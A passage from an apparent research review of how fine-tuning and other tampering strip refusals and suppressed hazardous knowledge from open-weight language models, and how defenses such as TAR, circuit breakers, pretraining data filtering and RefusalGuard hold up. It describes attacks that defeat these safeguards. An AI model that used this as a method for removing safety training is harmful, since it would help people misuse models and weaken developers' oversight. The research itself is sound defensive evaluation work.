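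Representation noising and TAR did worse in later tests. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, representation noising failed almost as completely as rerouting. TAR resisted best, but the model trained with it could barely hold a conversation, so it had little ability left to protect. Qi and colleagues had earlier found that changing the random seed, the training software or the data could overturn conclusions from the original tests of both methods.

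Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that the problem is general. They reviewed fifteen such defenses and found that each is designed to resist a limited kind of attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. The developer has to choose those limits before release, after which an attacker can train for as long as they like.

To test this, they applied six of the defenses to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps. The six did not include rerouting or either of the two defenses above. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to someone making the harmful request. Scores ended higher than they started in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37. On Llama-3.1-8B, in the most aggressive setting, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended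 one at 0.528.

The score rose in all 72 cases, but unevenly, and the smallest rise was only 0.022. One defense kept the Zephyr model's score below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable than the original from the start. In some other runs, the attacked model became more harmful but lost general ability, which an attacker wouldn't want.

Defenses that resist fine-tuning can still fail against cruder methods. Kuo and colleagues found that simple methods without fine-tuning raised attack success rates against models with such defenses from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

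### Does any defended model keep refusing?

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested refusal rather than suppressed knowledge. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. They used the same 0-to-1 harm score and counted only settings that lowered the model's score by no more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that condition, an attack can score well by producing a model that agrees to everything but knows very little.

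For each of the 21 models, at least one attack pushed the harm score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B with published defenses: circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, ReFAT, TAR, and CRL, a variant of circuit breakers with a contrastive loss. Without a defense, the highest harm score was 0.88. CRL lowered it to 0.87 and TAR to about 0.76. However, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

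The malicious attacks scored 0.85 on average against both the undefended model and CRL, so an attacker wouldn't have needed a lucky setting. Taking the worst result from hundreds of runs will exaggerate the danger a little, because some runs score high by luck, but luck can't explain much of the result here.

Some defenses helped against small amounts of harmful training. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defense called Booster against an attack of at most 64 steps in which 2% of the data was harmful. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defense tuned this way still ended at 0.82 or more. CRL also reduced the harm after fine-tuning on harmless data, from 0.35 to 0.26. These defenses may therefore be useful against accidents, such as a few bad examples in a customer's dataset.

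In a smaller test, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters had harm scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so the weakness isn't limited to small models.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning so easily restores access to dangerous knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without texts related to biological threats. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8–9% of the total. The weak filter worked the same way for most of training, but in the final stage it used a classifier to keep documents that the blocklist had flagged by mistake.

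For comparison, the team added two other defenses to the unfiltered model. One was circuit breaking, with the rerouting loss at six layers. The other combined it with latent adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker chooses the change $\delta$ to the internal states $h$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ L(\theta;\, h + \delta)$$

$\Delta$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the simulated attacker may make. Here the attacker acted on six layers and took four steps to improve $\delta$ for every training step.

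The team trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so this score was a weak measure of what it knew. They instead used 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone, plus a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. Circuit breaking worked slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the other version, and neither approach reduced general ability much.

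The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, over about 10,000 steps, better than the circuit-breaker models in nearly every comparison. O'Brien and colleagues put the advantage over earlier defenses at more than a factor of ten. The most telling test used ordinary encyclopedia text instead. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even though this text taught the model nothing about the subject, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

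Adding circuit breaking made up for some of the weaknesses of filtering. Filtered models can still use dangerous information in their prompts, and these models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented that. It also helped against prompts with 16 worked examples and against attacks on internal states, but it added little or no protection against fine-tuning. Every combination of defenses failed when the models were both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

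Researchers now dispute how much the filtering itself contributes. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) point out that different sets of weights can compute exactly the same outputs and still learn at different speeds. They changed the released models' weights without changing the outputs, using no new data or training, and then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps.

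| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account. The first column supports this conclusion. The second column matters more, since a model can memorize its training questions, but its results are less clear. In that column, the faster filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, and three runs per model are too few to tell whether the gap is real. The attack was also far shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Still, the number of fine-tuning steps an attack needs clearly depends on more than what a model knows, so it can't serve as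 a guarantee.

Some recent work makes the missing knowledge harder to teach. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this on medicine, a harmless subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed texts. They counted the fine-tuning tokens each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. With a billion parameters, the model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU, and 2.09 million after the new method. The number of tokens needed after the new method grew from 3 times the number for filtering alone in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

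Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. The figure for filtering is much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning many facts.

Filtering may not protect refusal itself. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and these weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for tendencies such as a willingness to comply. If so, a filtered model can lose its refusals as easily as any other, and the protection comes from its having less harmful knowledge to reveal when it complies.

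### What happens to the refusal direction

Fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes also often weakens refusal unintentionally. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three models during ordinary instruction training. In all three, it drifted away from the original direction, fastest at the start of training and strongly in the layers nearest the output.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, followed the drift in Llama-3.1-8B during training on just ten harmful examples. They treated refusal as a cone with $k$ dimensions, as Wollschläger and colleagues had, and compared the directions that span it before and after:

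$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert B_0^\top B_t \rVert_*$$

The columns of $B_0$ and $B_t$ are the old and new directions, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. With one direction, the drift is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.8 gives a drift of 0.2. As training went on, the drift grew, harmful prompts produced less of the old refusal signal, and the model answered more of those prompts.

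The drift may not be what causes the loss of refusal, since one can occur without the other. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained models on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples, mostly refusals of harmful requests. They trained the model either to write the replies in those examples or to keep its original output scores on them. The table gives averages for Llama-3-8B over three task orders.

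| Training | Similarity to old direction | Harmful requests answered | Refusals lost when current direction is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Tasks only | 0.89 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Tasks, learning the safe replies | 0.83 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Tasks, keeping the original scores | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |

The direction moved furthest in the safest model. The mismatch was even larger in Mistral 7B, where learning the safe replies gave a similarity of 0.72 and an attack success rate of 1%. Keeping the original scores gave a similarity of 0.98 and an attack success rate of 47%. That rate was high because the original Mistral already answered about half of the harmful requests.

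In Llama, the old direction mostly seems to still control refusal after ordinary fine-tuning. The model in the second row refuses less, but its remaining refusals depend on a single direction almost as much as before. That new direction has a similarity of 0.89 to the old one, so removing it also removes about 79% of any signal along the old one. The researchers didn't ablate the old direction itself in the fine-tuned models. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tested adding an old direction instead. Building the original model's refusal direction into a medically fine-tuned Llama 2 cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 31% to 4%, so the fine-tuned model could still use that direction to refuse. The Mistral results are harder to interpret because, after the three tasks, the model refused only 15% of the harmful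 test prompts, and ablation slightly raised that figure.

The 6% in the third row is surprising, because in the tests of ReFAT and DeepRefusal, extra refusal training alone gave Llama 3 little protection against ablation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ablated a direction from one fixed layer and used 60 prompts, and they acknowledge that refusal may instead depend on another direction or layer. The training also raised mistaken refusals from 4.8% to 24.9% on a test of harmless requests that sound risky.

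RefusalGuard instead tries to keep the refusal directions fixed. It freezes the original weights, learns small edits to the internal states, and penalizes the part of each edit that lies along those directions. Asif and Amiri report attack success rates close to those of the original models. But this protects only a model whose owner wants to keep the refusals, since anyone else can leave the penalty out.

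### Open weights and served models

No published defense has kept a capable open-weight model refusing through a determined search over fine-tuning attacks, and fine-tuning on ten examples can be enough to weaken refusal. If a model lacks dangerous knowledge, an attacker has to train that knowledge into it. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can easily run thousands, so the obstacle is good training data. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and actually dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

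If a company serves a model through an interface and keeps the weights to itself, outsiders can fine-tune the model only if the weights leak or the company sells fine-tuning as a service. When it sells the service, the company can screen the data, mix in safety examples, and test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it.

Fine-tuning tests are still informative about models that users can only prompt. In the biology experiments by Che and colleagues, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models, and at least as well as private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of 65. A model that withstood fine-tuning would probably withstand prompts too. Failing the test is much weaker evidence of danger, since tampering took the rerouted model to 66% and the best prompt attack took it only to 28%. But each of those prompt attacks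 had to work for every question at once, and attackers who adapt to each request have done far better against circuit breakers. All 65 models came from Llama-3-8B, and the matching experiment on refusal had only nine models, too few to establish a reliable correlation.

Filtering training data may suit models served by a company better than open-weight models. Its main weakness is that a filtered model can still use information in documents it receives, but a company that controls the interface can decide who supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only vetted biologists access to a restricted library through the model.
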